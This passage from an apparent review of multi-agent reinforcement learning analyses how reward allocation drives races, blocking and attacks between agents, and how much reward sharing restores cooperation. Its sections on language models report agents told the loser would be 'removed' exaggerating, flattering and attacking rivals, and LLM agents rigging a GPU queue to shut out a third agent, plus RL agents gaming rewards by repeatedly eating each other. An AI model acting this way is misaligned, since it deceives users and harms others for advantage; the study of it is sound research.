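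The settings of the simulated market explain why this is expensive. An agent that sells 500,000 shares in one day lowers the price it gets by $1.25 a share, compared with about 2 cents if it sells them evenly over 60 days. The one-day sale also causes a lasting price drop of 12.5 cents, which hurts a rival that has yet to sell, but the seller loses much more per share than the rival does.

The reward formula may have encouraged the rush to sell. It measures how far the expected cost of the unsold shares falls each day, so an agent that sells everything at once gets the largest possible reward for that day. The competitive rule then compares the two agents day by day instead of at the end.

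A rival can make an agent rush to sell even when the reward isn't winner-takes-all. In another test, Bao and Liu trained an agent alongside a competitor that sold the same amount every day, and they mention no reward for beating it. The agent sold everything within two days, compared with about 20 when it had the market to itself. Sharing a market may therefore explain some of the harm in the main experiment, although both agents did much better when they shared it under individual reward.

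The study is a clear example of competition making both sides worse off. It does not reliably estimate how often that happens or how large the loss is, because it reports no repeat runs and even its best agents had a shortfall about 20% above the theoretical optimum.

### Who gets the prize in a tie

A winner-takes-all rule must specify what happens in a tie, and the choice can reverse the incentive. In the ten-agent example, random tie-breaking led nine agents to gamble. Suppose instead that every agent tied for first receives the full prize. If all ten stay safe, they all win, and an agent that gambles alone cuts its chance of winning from 100% to 20%. All ten staying safe is therefore an equilibrium, with an expected total yield of 50. Universal gambling is also an equilibrium, because gambling becomes the better choice once eight rivals gamble. This rule can award up to ten prizes instead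 of one, so it changes the total reward as well as how it is divided.

The wrestling contest used the opposite rule, with both agents losing 1,000 in a draw. If a draw had given each agent zero reward, two equally good wrestlers could have stood still and received the same reward they would get on average by fighting. The penalty made standing still the worst option for both.

*Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) compared two tie rules in a game where agents repeatedly race for a prize of 100. An agent that arrives alone receives all of it. In the main version, no one gets the prize if every agent arrives at once. In the alternative, agents that arrive together split it equally.

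With two agents, the best way to avoid collisions is to take turns. Each then receives 100 every second round, an average of 50 per round. If the prize vanishes in a collision, agents that collide every round receive nothing. If the prize is split equally instead, they receive 50 each per round, as much as they would by taking turns, so they have no reason to learn to alternate.

The researchers measured turn-taking with two scores that equal 1 when agents alternate perfectly. CALT scores short runs of rounds, with lower values for ties and repeat winners. Rotational periodicity measures how often and how regularly each agent wins.

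| Two agents | CALT | Rotational periodicity |
|---|---|---|
| Prize vanishes in a collision | 0.315 | 0.606 |
| Equal split in a collision | 0.230 | 0.325 |
| Random play | 0.486 | 0.755 |

The equal split made turn-taking worse, as expected from the incentives. But the agents didn't learn to alternate well under either rule, since both pairs scored below agents that moved at random. Even when collisions earned no reward, learning tended towards one agent winning every time.

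The tie rule mattered less in larger groups. Papadopoulos and colleagues say the differences were within 1–2% with three or more agents, but they also report a 9.8% fall in CALT with three. With five or more agents, the two rules gave nearly the same scores. The main results average only two runs. All the learners used tables of estimated values, so stronger learning algorithms might respond differently.

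Splitting a reward can also draw too many agents to the same place. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, modelled two foragers on a line with a small reward at the near end and a larger, undiscovered one at the far end. Foragers at the same site split its reward. Each forager has a fixed exploration rate, the probability that it makes a random move instead of heading for the best reward it has found.

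In one example, the near site yields 1 per step and the far site yields 2.1. With one forager at each site, the pair collects 3.1 per step. If the forager at the near site joins the one at the far site, its own reward rises from 1 to 1.05, but the pair's total falls from 3.1 to 2.1.

The model has equilibria in which both foragers explore, both stay, or one explores while the other stays, depending on the distance between the sites and the size of the far reward. In the example above, with the sites four steps apart, the equilibrium in which both explore yields 84% of the best stable outcome. Yet when the foragers adjusted their exploration rates in small steps, they reached that equilibrium from 83% of starting points.

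If the first forager to reach the far site kept all of that site's reward, the other would do better at the near site, and the pair would collect 3.1 in total. Wolfe and Plotkin did not test this rule, which would also give both foragers a stronger reason to race for the far site.

### Language models told that only one would survive

Language models can react to a description of a prize before they are trained on it. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked groups of models to discuss a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, they told each model that the discussion was a zero-sum game with only one winner, and that the loser would get nothing and "be removed from the platform". They also told each model that its first priority was to complete the task.

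The researchers told these agents about the incentive but did not train them on it, so the results show how existing models respond to a description of a contest, not what agents learn from winner-takes-all reward.

The main group was four leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. They answered difficult factual questions, developed research proposals and wrote persuasive essays. Another language model rated their answers for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about their own work and attacks on others. Higher scores in the last three rows mean more of this behaviour, which the researchers call over-competition.

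| Measure | Ordinary debate | One-winner debate | One-winner debate with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, factual questions | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Factuality, research proposals | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Factuality, persuasive essays | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Over-competition, factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Over-competition, research proposals | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Over-competition, persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

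Competition made the answers less accurate on all three tasks, and the models mostly competed by exaggerating the value of their own contributions. The effect was much larger on the two open-ended tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that a task without a correct answer leaves more room for exaggeration. It is also harder to win by exaggerating on a factual question if someone can check the answer.

The fair judge was another model that commented on each round using criteria such as correctness and clarity. It reduced over-competition on every task and improved factuality on the open-ended ones, but accuracy on the factual questions fell by half. The researchers think its comments may have discouraged the guesses needed to solve hard search problems. The models adapted to whichever judge seemed to control the prize, and they flattered more when a biased judge favoured certain agents whatever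 they wrote.

The competitive instructions combined a single prize with a threat of removal, so the experiment doesn't show which of them changed the behaviour. A useful control would threaten to remove the whole group if the answer was wrong. If the models still boasted and attacked each other, the threat would be a better explanation than competition for the prize.

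## When agents learn to act first against rivals

An agent can gain an advantage over its rivals by limiting what they can use. Adversarial pre-emption means taking, blocking or disabling something before a rival can use it. Agents have an obvious reason to do this when they compete for a single prize, but they also learn to do it when each agent keeps what it earns.

The term covers four different acts. Suppose robots A and B share one charging point.

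| Act | What A does |
|---|---|
| Racing to claim a resource | Plugs in at 60% battery, earlier than it needs to, because B is on its way |
| Blocking access | Parks across the entrance to the charging bay so that B can't get in |
| Disabling a rival | Knocks B over, then charges whenever it likes |
| Striking first from fear | Knocks B over because it expects B to do the same |

An agent that attacks a rival to avoid being attacked looks the same to an observer as one that disables a rival for gain, but the two require different remedies. A designer can stop attacks made for gain by removing the gain, while an agent that attacks to protect itself may continue until it has reason to expect that its rival won't attack.

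Sabotage is deliberate damage to a rival's work or equipment. It can be pre-emptive, as when A knocks B over before B starts work, but A can also sabotage B later by wrecking a delivery that B has already finished. Pre-emption doesn't require sabotage either, since A can act first just by plugging in early.

### A race that uses up the prize

In *A Reverse War of Attrition*, Stańczak and Struski (2026) credit economists' standard model of racing to a 1985 paper by Fudenberg and Tirole on when firms adopt a new technology.

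In a simple example, a fruit is worth t at time t until it ripens fully at time 10, and picking it carries a penalty of 1. A lone agent waits until 10 and earns 9 (ignoring discounting). If a rival also plans to pick at 10, the agent does better by picking at 9.9 and earning 8.9. The rival's best reply is to pick at 9.8, and so on. The undercutting ends at time 1, when the fruit's value equals the penalty. One agent then picks it and earns nothing, so the whole 9 is lost to early picking, without either agent damaging the fruit.

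If the agents split the reward and the picking cost equally, each receives half the net value no matter who picks, so both wait until time 10 and receive 4.5 each. Relative reward makes winning the race matter more, because losing lowers an agent's score by as much as winning raises it. The race still ends at time 1, because picking any earlier would lower an agent's own score.

Simulated agents act in discrete time steps, which makes the race less severe. Suppose that a coin toss settles ties and only the winner incurs the cost. If both agents plan to pick at time T, each expects a reward of (T − 1)/2. An agent that picks one step earlier gets α(T − 2), where α is the own-weight, the share of its own reward that it keeps. It therefore gains by going earlier only if α(T − 2) > (T − 1)/2.

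| Own-weight α | Latest date at which neither agent gains by going a step earlier | Net value of the fruit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (individual reward) | 3 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.5 (equal split) | 10 | 9 |

Partial sharing therefore helps only because the time steps are coarse. If agents can always act slightly earlier than their rivals, any weight above one half on their own reward leads them to act at time 1 again.

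*Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2015) describes Fudenberg and Tirole's analysis, in which the threat of pre-emption destroys the leader's advantage and each firm can expect no more than it would get by coming second. Steg and Thijssen's own example has two coffee shops that run the same franchise and compete away all their profit. Either shop can pay to switch to a different franchise, but if both switch, they are back to competing with each other and have both paid for the change.

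Suppose a shop gets 10 if it switches alone, 4 if only the other switches, and −2 if both do. In equilibrium, each shop switches with probability (10 − 4)/(10 + 2) = ½, and they repeat this until at least one switches. The three possible outcomes are then equally likely, so a shop expects (10 + 4 − 2)/3 = 4, the same as if it had let the other go first.

Agents race to act first only when going first is worth more than going second. If it is better to be the only shop with the old franchise than the only one with the new, each shop wants the other to pay for the switch, and both put it off. Economists call this a war of attrition. The agents in Cleanup that left others to clean the river were in a similar position. Stańczak and Struski describe a case between a race and a war of attrition, in which two shops still hold stock they bought before their costs rose. The first to raise its prices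 sends customers to the other, but the one that waits too long may run out of stock.

### When disabling a rival pays

An agent that reaches a resource first deprives its rival of only that resource, but an agent that disables its rival may, for a while, take everything the rival would have collected. Whether disabling a rival is worthwhile depends on the allocation scheme.

Suppose an attack costs the attacker c, moves Δ from the rival to the attacker, and destroys a further L of the rival's reward. The attacker's environment reward changes by Δ − c and the rival's by −(Δ + L). With two agents and own-weight α, the attacker's training reward changes by

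α(Δ − c) − (1 − α)(Δ + L)

This is positive when

α > (Δ + L)/(2Δ + L − c)

provided that Δ exceeds c. If it doesn't, the attack pays at no own-weight. For Δ = 3, L = 1 and c = 1, the threshold is 4/6, or about 0.67. The attacker gains 2 and the rival loses 4, so the pair loses 2.

| Allocation scheme | Change in the attacker's training reward |
|---|---|
| Relative reward | +6 |
| Individual reward (α = 1) | +2 |
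| α = 0.75 | +0.5 |
| α = 0.67 | 0 |
| Equal split (α = 0.5) | −1 |
| Full payment to each | −2 |

Under an equal split, the transfer Δ cancels out and the attacker gets −(c + L)/2, so the attack never increases the attacker's reward, no matter how much it takes from the rival.

Relative reward has the opposite effect, because the rival's losses count as the attacker's gains. The attacker gains 2Δ + L − c, so it can profit even when Δ = 0, provided that L exceeds c. This is pure denial, where the attacker benefits only from making the rival worse off.

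Under winner-takes-all reward, as with the two collectors earlier, the attack has to change who is ahead.

The threshold is lower in larger groups. When one of n agents attacks another, the victim's loss is spread over the average of n − 1 agents, so the condition becomes

α > (Δ + L)/((n − 1)(Δ − c) + Δ + L)

With ten agents and the same numbers, an agent gains by attacking at any own-weight above 0.18. Under an equal split, now α = 0.1, it still does not gain. An own-weight that prevents attacks between two agents may therefore fail to prevent them among ten.

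All this assumes that the attack works, that the victim doesn't retaliate and that L isn't negative. The last assumption fails if removing the rival saves the group more than the attack costs, and then even agents that split rewards equally gain from the attack. With Δ = 3, c = 1 and L = −2, the pair's total rises by 1 and each agent gains 0.5.

### Shooting over apples

Besides Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues tested Gathering, a game in which agents learned to attack. Two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 to the agent that picks it and grows back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the target from the game for a set time. A hit itself doesn't change either agent's reward, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself.

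The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out. After 40 million training steps, agents shot more often when apples were scarce or removed agents stayed out for a long time. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the rate of shooting changed later, it almost always rose.

This fits the threshold. Under individual reward, α = 1 and L drops out, so an attack is worthwhile whenever Δ exceeds c. The term c is the picking time an agent loses while it aims, and Δ is the number of extra apples it gets while its rival is away. Longer time-outs increase Δ. When apples are very plentiful, Δ is almost zero because the agent already has more than it can pick. Leibo and colleagues found that agents in these conditions didn't learn to attack, however much weight they gave to future rewards.

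But the removed rival would still lose its own harvest, so L is large exactly where Δ is small. Agents trained on relative reward should therefore keep shooting even when there is plenty for both. Leibo and colleagues used individual reward throughout, so they did not test this prediction, but their results show that pre-emption doesn't require winner-takes-all reward or any other explicit reward for beating a rival.

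The agents' behavior depended on how well they could learn to attack, as well as on their incentives. Agents with larger neural networks shot more. An agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but it has to track the rival to hit it. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also shot more, probably because an attack takes time now and brings apples later. Agents with a larger store of past experience shot less, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to extra experience helping an agent more with dodging than with aiming.

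### Greed and fear

Leibo and colleagues also measured what an agent gained by being aggressive. They paired learned peaceful and aggressive policies in every combination and averaged the rewards. Most of the resulting social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, which give an agent two reasons to attack. One is greed, since an agent with a peaceful rival earns more by removing it. The other is fear, since an agent with an aggressive rival earns more by fighting than by staying peaceful. Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none.

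Fear can lead an agent to attack even without greed. In another standard game, the stag hunt, Leibo and colleagues give each agent 4 if both are peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and its victim gets 0. An agent wouldn't attack a rival it trusted, since 4 is more than 3. But if it puts the chance of an attack at 60%, it expects 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 from staying peaceful and 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 from attacking. It therefore attacks, and if the rival reasons the same way, both get 1.

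Gathering is at best suggestive evidence that learning agents strike first out of fear. On average, fighting benefits an agent facing an aggressive rival, but that is as good a reason to shoot back as to shoot first. The researchers measured how often agents fired, not who fired first. One way to separate the motives would be to train an agent among unarmed rivals, since any attacks it still learned could not come from fear.

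### Attacks that saved the orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment as part of a larger study, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Their agents also collect apples under individual reward, but the apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An empty spot has a 10% chance of regrowing an apple at each step if more than four apples are close by, and a 1% chance if one or two are. If there are none, the spot stays empty for the rest of the episode. An agent can tag another with a beam, which removes the target for 25 steps. As in Gathering, tagging doesn't directly affect anyone's reward.

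The agents went through three phases of learning. For about the first 900 episodes, they wandered and picked whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, tagging brought no benefit, and the agents soon stopped tagging. Then they became good at finding apples and stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as much as they had when acting at random.

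From about episode 1,500, the agents discovered that tagging a rival left more apples for themselves. They first did this when apples were very scarce, and later when apples were more plentiful. As tagging increased, the harvest recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its original level. This happened because some agents were always out of the game, so fewer were picking and the trees had time to recover, not because the agents had learned restraint. When the researchers disabled the tagging beam, the agents often used up the apples before the end of the episode.

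In the threshold, L was negative for at least some attacks. An agent that was removed lost some apples, but its removal protected the stock for everyone, so the total could rise.

Agents could still tag too often. Perolat and colleagues compared policies that tagged with policies that didn't. Late in training, each agent did better by tagging, no matter what the others did, so the only equilibrium was for all of them to tag. But the average return was highest when seven agents didn't tag. Under individual reward, an agent isn't penalized for the harvest its victim loses, so it tags more often than is good for the group.

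Perolat and colleagues did not test pooled rewards, but pooling might have saved the orchard without any attacks. In their study, a lone agent learned to harvest sustainably because all the losses from overpicking fell on it. Agents that pooled all their rewards would have the same incentive, though they might find it harder to learn from a reward that combined the results of everyone's actions.

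In one version of the experiment, only one of twelve agents could tag others. It learned to attack even though no other agent could tag it, so fear of being tagged can't explain its attacks. It drove the others out of one part of the map and kept a healthy stock of apples there, while the other eleven depleted the rest of the map and collected less than it did. This is blocking, and the tagger used a weapon to do it, so the four acts can combine.

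When all twelve agents could tag, walls made a large difference. On maps divided into regions with one entrance each, an agent could easily guard its region, and rewards became more unequal. The first agent to learn how to keep others out did best for a long time. If its region also had faster-growing apples, the others never caught up. Adding entrances or removing the walls took the advantage away. The allocation scheme was the same on every map, so a designer may be able to prevent blocking by changing the layout.

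### When eating your partner helps you both

Agents that share reward equally shouldn't attack each other if the equal split makes attacks unprofitable. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) report an apparent exception in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*.

One study used a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents hunt small scripted cells, which move faster than the agents. The agents catch more prey by surrounding it together, but the larger agent can also eat the smaller one.

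In the standard version of the game, an agent receives a reward of x for eating a mass of x and a penalty of x for losing that much. Under individual reward, the agents first learned to hunt and sometimes did so together. Then one would eat the other by accident and collect a large reward, which made it more aggressive. Eventually, the threat of attack led both to keep their distance and hunt alone. When the agents split rewards equally, the gain and loss from one eating the other cancel, and Tang and colleagues found that agents trained this way reliably learned to cooperate.

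In the "aggressive" version, the agent that loses mass is not penalised. The table shows the results under different training rewards. The last column gives one agent's score under the game's original rules, so the rows are comparable.

| Sharing in training | Reward for eating the partner | Attacks per episode | Joint hunts per episode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
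| None | Zero | 0.5 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Equal split | Half | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Equal split | Zero | 0.3 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| None | Zero at first, then full | 0.9 | 2.0 | 8.9 |

Agents that split rewards equally, with the reward for eating each other set to half its usual value, attacked more often than individually rewarded agents with the full reward. The derivation explains why. Being eaten carries no immediate penalty, so Δ + L = 0 and the threshold is zero. When the attacker earns x, the pair's total reward rises by x, and an equal split gives the victim half of it.

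In many of these "attacks", the agent being eaten cooperated. When the agents split rewards equally and eating earned the full reward, the smaller agent often waited in a corner for its partner to eat it. In another case, one agent split itself into pieces and let the other eat some of them, and later they swapped roles. They could repeat this indefinitely and earn reward each time from the same mass, much as the Pong agents avoided penalties by never serving.

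The number of attacks is therefore a poor measure of hostility here. The agents in the first and last rows of the table ended with the same reward rule, yet those in the last row attacked more than twice as often and scored far higher, because they had learned to take turns being eaten.

The two rows with no reward for eating best isolate the effect of sharing. In those rows, attacks fell from 0.5 to 0.3 per episode when the agents shared rewards. The drop is in the expected direction, but each figure comes from only three training runs. Agents in both rows also ate each other, which the immediate reward can't explain.

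### The agents that cared most fired most

A second apparent exception comes from an April 2026 preprint, *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026). It links five agents in networks of different shapes and has them play Harvest, an apple game like the one above but with direct penalties for violence. An agent loses 1 point for firing a beam and 50 for being hit.

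In the main version, each agent received its own reward plus the full reward of every neighbour in the network. In a star, one central agent is linked to the other four, which are linked only to it, so its training reward is the total for all five agents. In a wheel, each outer agent is also linked to the two beside it on the rim.

The central agent fired the least early in training, as one would expect, since every hit takes 51 off its own training reward. Its firing then rose sharply.

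| Network | Agent | Firing, early stage | Firing, middle stage | Firing, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Centre | 1.2 | 503.2 | 18.5 |
| Star | Average of the others | 23.0 | 117.2 | 19.3 |
| Wheel | Centre | 1.2 | 46.4 | 16.6 |
| Wheel | Average of the others | 2.8 | 25.6 | 7.3 |

(The figures are sums over stages of different lengths, averaged over five training runs. It is safer to compare agents within a stage than to compare one stage with another.)

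Gao and Ventresca interpret much of the later firing as protective. In their view, the best-connected agent punishes others for stripping the orchard, even though punishing puts it at a disadvantage, because it benefits when its neighbours do well. In most of the networks, the best-connected agents fired a lot and collected few apples, which fits this interpretation. In the star, however, the central agent learned to punish in only two of the five runs. In the other three it rarely fired by the end, while the outer agents shot at each other over apples. The star also had the lowest collective return of any network.

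Protective firing is possible in principle, for the same reason that tagging helped the commons. But a hit lowers the group's reward by 51, which is more than the roughly 48 an average agent earned in a whole episode in the baseline without a network. To be worthwhile, a hit would have to save the group more than 51. A miss lowers the group's reward by just 1 and might still scare an agent away from the last few apples. Gao and Ventresca counted shots, not hits, so their figures don't show whether the shots hit or missed.

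Protection is also a weak explanation for the burst in the middle. Unclear credit could have caused it. The central agent's reward includes every penalty that any agent incurs, so a few hits between other agents could easily hide the effect of its own shots. The central agent may therefore have taken longer to learn that firing didn't help. The researchers could check by adapting the test for idle agents and giving the central agent a policy that never fires. If its training reward went up, the firing was a mistake.

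### Three language models and one cheap GPU

In the March 2026 study *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that language-model agents manipulated a queue to get scarce computing time. The researchers told three agents to complete jobs as cheaply as possible on a shared GPU. Each job had a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The GPU cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour for the next 24. Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the low price, and received $500 when it finished that stage.

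The agents queue in the order A, B, C and go to the back after each stage. An agent that has just finished a stage may use a "guarantee" to move one other agent to the front.

In four of six trials, A used the guarantee after its first stage, always choosing C. C did the same for A in four trials. When guarantees were free, A and C tended to alternate stages, which took 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20 hours and used up all the cheap time. B had only $180 and could not pay the $900 needed to run its first stage at the higher price. When each guarantee cost $80, the alliance usually didn't last. A finished its job, C finished only its first stage, and agents less often took all the cheap hours and left another unable to finish.

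This is blocking, since A and C kept B from the cheap hours without harming it directly. In some trials, A explained that it wanted an ally. In others, it wrote that its own profit would be the same either way and that the move "introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me". That is denial with Δ = 0 and c = 0. An agent that cares only about its own profit should be indifferent to such a move, yet A made it. However, the reasons a model gives may not be what caused its choice. A's refusal to help B also isn't evidence of hostility, because B was already next in line.

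The study makes the alliance look more harmful than it was. Without guarantees, all three agents would run their first stage, leaving two cheap hours. Each would then have $500 and need $600 for the second stage, so none of them would finish. The cheap period has room for only two complete jobs, and A and C completed two between them.

As in the one-winner debates, the agents received instructions but no training. Huang and colleagues also gave every agent a selfish goal. Agents that pooled their money and valued every finished job equally would also have good reason to jump the queue, since two finished jobs are better than none. One agent would still be left out, but it would share in what the others gained.

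## How much sharing is enough

An agent that receives a share of other agents' rewards has a reason to help them, but the share may be too small to change what it does. Whether the share is large enough depends on how much reward the agent gives up by helping and how much the others gain.

### The cooperation threshold

Suppose an agent can help its partner. Helping lowers the agent's own environment reward by c and raises its partner's by b. With own-weight α, the agent's training reward changes by

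(1 − α)b − αc

which is positive when

α < b/(b + c)

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Willis and colleagues (2023) calculate that the threshold is therefore 3/4, meaning an agent cooperates only if its own reward makes up less than 3/4 of the mix. At exactly 3/4, the agent receives the following training rewards:

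| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 1 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

At α = 0.75, an agent does equally well by cooperating or defecting. It gains 0.04 by cooperating at α = 0.74 and loses 0.04 at α = 0.76. These differences are tiny, but lowering α from 0.76 to 0.74 changes the best action for both agents from defecting to cooperating, which raises their total environment reward from 2 to 6.

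The attack threshold in the previous section is the same formula, where c is what an agent gives up by not attacking and b is the loss its rival avoids.

Sharing can also stop agents from attacking out of fear of being attacked. In the stag hunt described earlier, staying peaceful towards an attacker lowers an agent's reward by 1 and raises its rival's by 2, so the threshold is 2/3. Below that, an agent does better by staying peaceful even if it is certain its rival will attack.

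### Larger groups need more sharing

In a group of n, help worth b in total adds only b/(n − 1) to the average of the others' rewards, so the threshold becomes

α < b/(b + (n − 1)c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, this gives:

| Group size | Cooperation threshold | Own-weight under an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Agents in a group of 100 would have to give away about 97% of their own reward, but much of this sharing may be unnecessary. Willis and colleagues describe a ring in which each agent can help only the next one. In this ring, it is enough for each agent to give a quarter of its reward to the agent that can help it, however large the ring is.

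This saving disappears if every agent affects every other agent equally. In that case, the agents have to share with everybody and cannot improve on the thresholds in the table.

### Finding the threshold by training

A Markov game has no table that lists b and c, so Willis and colleagues (2025) estimated the threshold by experiment. They first trained agents on individual reward, adding one agent at a time, then lowered the own-weight in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step. The threshold is the highest own-weight at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total at any own-weight.

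They trained seven agents with PPO, using five random seeds. One environment was a version of Cleanup. The other, Commons Harvest, resembles the orchard game in the previous section, with the apples in separate patches that never recover once emptied.

Under individual reward, groups of two to four agents harvested the apples sustainably in all five runs. With five or more agents, the harvest collapsed because each agent bore too little of the damage it did. The next table shows the results when the seven agents shared rewards.

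| Own-weight | Total reward, Commons Harvest | Total reward, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 ± 231 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 ± 504 |

(The ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs.)

The estimated threshold lies between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. At an own-weight of 0.29, each agent still gets 2.5 times as much reward from eating an apple as it gets when any one of the others eats one.

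The change in Commons Harvest is abrupt. The large spread at 0.46 and 0.33 suggests that some runs had already recovered while others had not, so the averages make the change look smoother than it was in any single run. The environment probably makes the change more abrupt, since taking the last apple in a patch ends all future harvests there. Cleanup changes more gradually, perhaps because an agent can always clean a little more or start a little earlier. A sharp threshold in the incentives therefore needn't produce a sharp change in behaviour.

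### Why learning can fail below the threshold

Even at an own-weight of 1/7, an equal split, the seven agents in Commons Harvest collected less in total than a single agent did alone. Each would have earned more if one had used the lone agent's policy and the other six had stayed in an empty corner. The equal split aligned their incentives, but they hadn't learned to coordinate.

The amount of sharing needed also depends on what agents have already learned. Willis and colleagues trained a second set of agents that had practised alone and never learned to compete. These agents learned to cooperate at an own-weight slightly above the estimated threshold, although more slowly. The estimates therefore measure how much sharing it takes to make selfish agents cooperate, which may be more than it takes to prevent agents from becoming selfish.

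Agents may also need to act differently from one another. In one three-player game in the 2023 paper, the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. Sharing at the same own-weight can make each of the three best outcomes an equilibrium, but it gives the players no way to decide who gets to defect.

Finally, sharing doesn't help agents learn from delayed consequences. In Externality Mushrooms, a third environment from the 2025 paper, eating a red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1, and eating a green one gives the group a reward of 2, divided equally. Eating either kind makes more of that kind grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green. Agents that trained in the full group from the start ate almost only red, because the benefit of green came too late for them to connect it to their choice. Agents that started training alone, with others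 added over time, learned to eat green without any sharing. Their total reward fell slightly when they then began to share.

### Stopping short of an equal split

In both Commons Harvest and Cleanup, the agents that had practised alone did best when trained at the estimated threshold, better than with an equal split. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent can more easily learn what its actions achieve when it keeps more of its own reward.

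Extending the robot calculation from the section on free riding shows how large this effect can be. In a team of ten, the number of tries that a robot with own-weight α needs in each direction to learn to turn right is

32 × (1 + (1 − α)²/(9α²))

provided that the whole benefit of turning right goes into the robot's own environment reward. Suppose the robot also has to learn to help, which costs it 1 and brings the other nine robots 3 in total. The same test gives the number of tries for that too.

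| Own-weight | Tries to learn to turn right | Robot's gain from helping | Tries to learn to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | −1 | Never learns |
| 0.5 | 36 | −0.33 | Never learns |
| 0.25 | 64 | 0 | Never learns |
| 0.2 | 89 | +0.07 | 800 |
| 0.15 | 146 | +0.13 | 185 |
| 0.1 (equal split) | 320 | +0.20 | 80 |

Most of the noise appears close to the equal split. But just below the threshold, the reward for helping is so small that the robot takes a very long time to detect it. A robot that must learn both skills does best between the two, at about 0.15 in this example.

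The best weight for a robot to give its own reward depends on both the learning algorithm and the task. An equal split does less harm when the algorithm filters out the other robots' contributions to the shared reward. When a task requires little help between robots, sharing adds noise without any benefit.

### Fixed sharing: social value orientation

The simplest approach is to fix the amount of sharing before training. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) tests a variation in which preferences can differ between agents. It borrows social value orientation from psychology, where the term describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others.

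They express a division as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

If our two collectors have 6 and 2, A's angle is about 18° and B's is about 72°. Equal rewards give 45°, and an agent that gets nothing while the others get something has an angle of 90°. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward for missing it:

training reward = own reward − w × |target angle − θ|

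where w sets how much the target matters.

A target angle is a weaker form of sharing than an own-weight, because no reward passes from one agent to another. The angle also ignores the size of the rewards. Two agents that get 1 each meet a 45° target just as well as two that get 6 each, so the target itself gives them no reason to prefer the higher rewards.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play either Cleanup or HarvestPatch, which resembles Commons Harvest. Every agent in a uniform population had the same target, while the targets in mixed populations varied around an average, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. An equality score of 1 means every agent earned the same.

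| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | Equality | Cleanup: total reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
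| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Cleanup again seems to have a threshold. Mixed populations earned almost nothing at average angles up to 45° and much more above that. At 60°, the standard deviation in reward between populations was 335, larger than the mean reward, so some populations probably cooperated while others still failed.

The uniform 90° populations earned a lot but divided it very unequally. Every agent preferred that the others get the reward, so most of them did the work and a few ended up collecting the apples against their own preference. McKee and colleagues therefore compared the median agent's reward, and they conclude that diversity helps. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones, and in Cleanup it was 14.4 and 4.2.

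The evidence for diversity is weaker than these medians suggest. Uniform and mixed populations share only one average target, 45°, where the mixed populations did only slightly better, and in HarvestPatch the difference was small compared with the variation between populations. The mixed 75° population stood out in Cleanup, but no uniform population had a target of 75°, so it may have done well because 75° is a good target rather than because its members differed. Among mixed populations with a high average target, a wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median in HarvestPatch, but the equivalent effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant.

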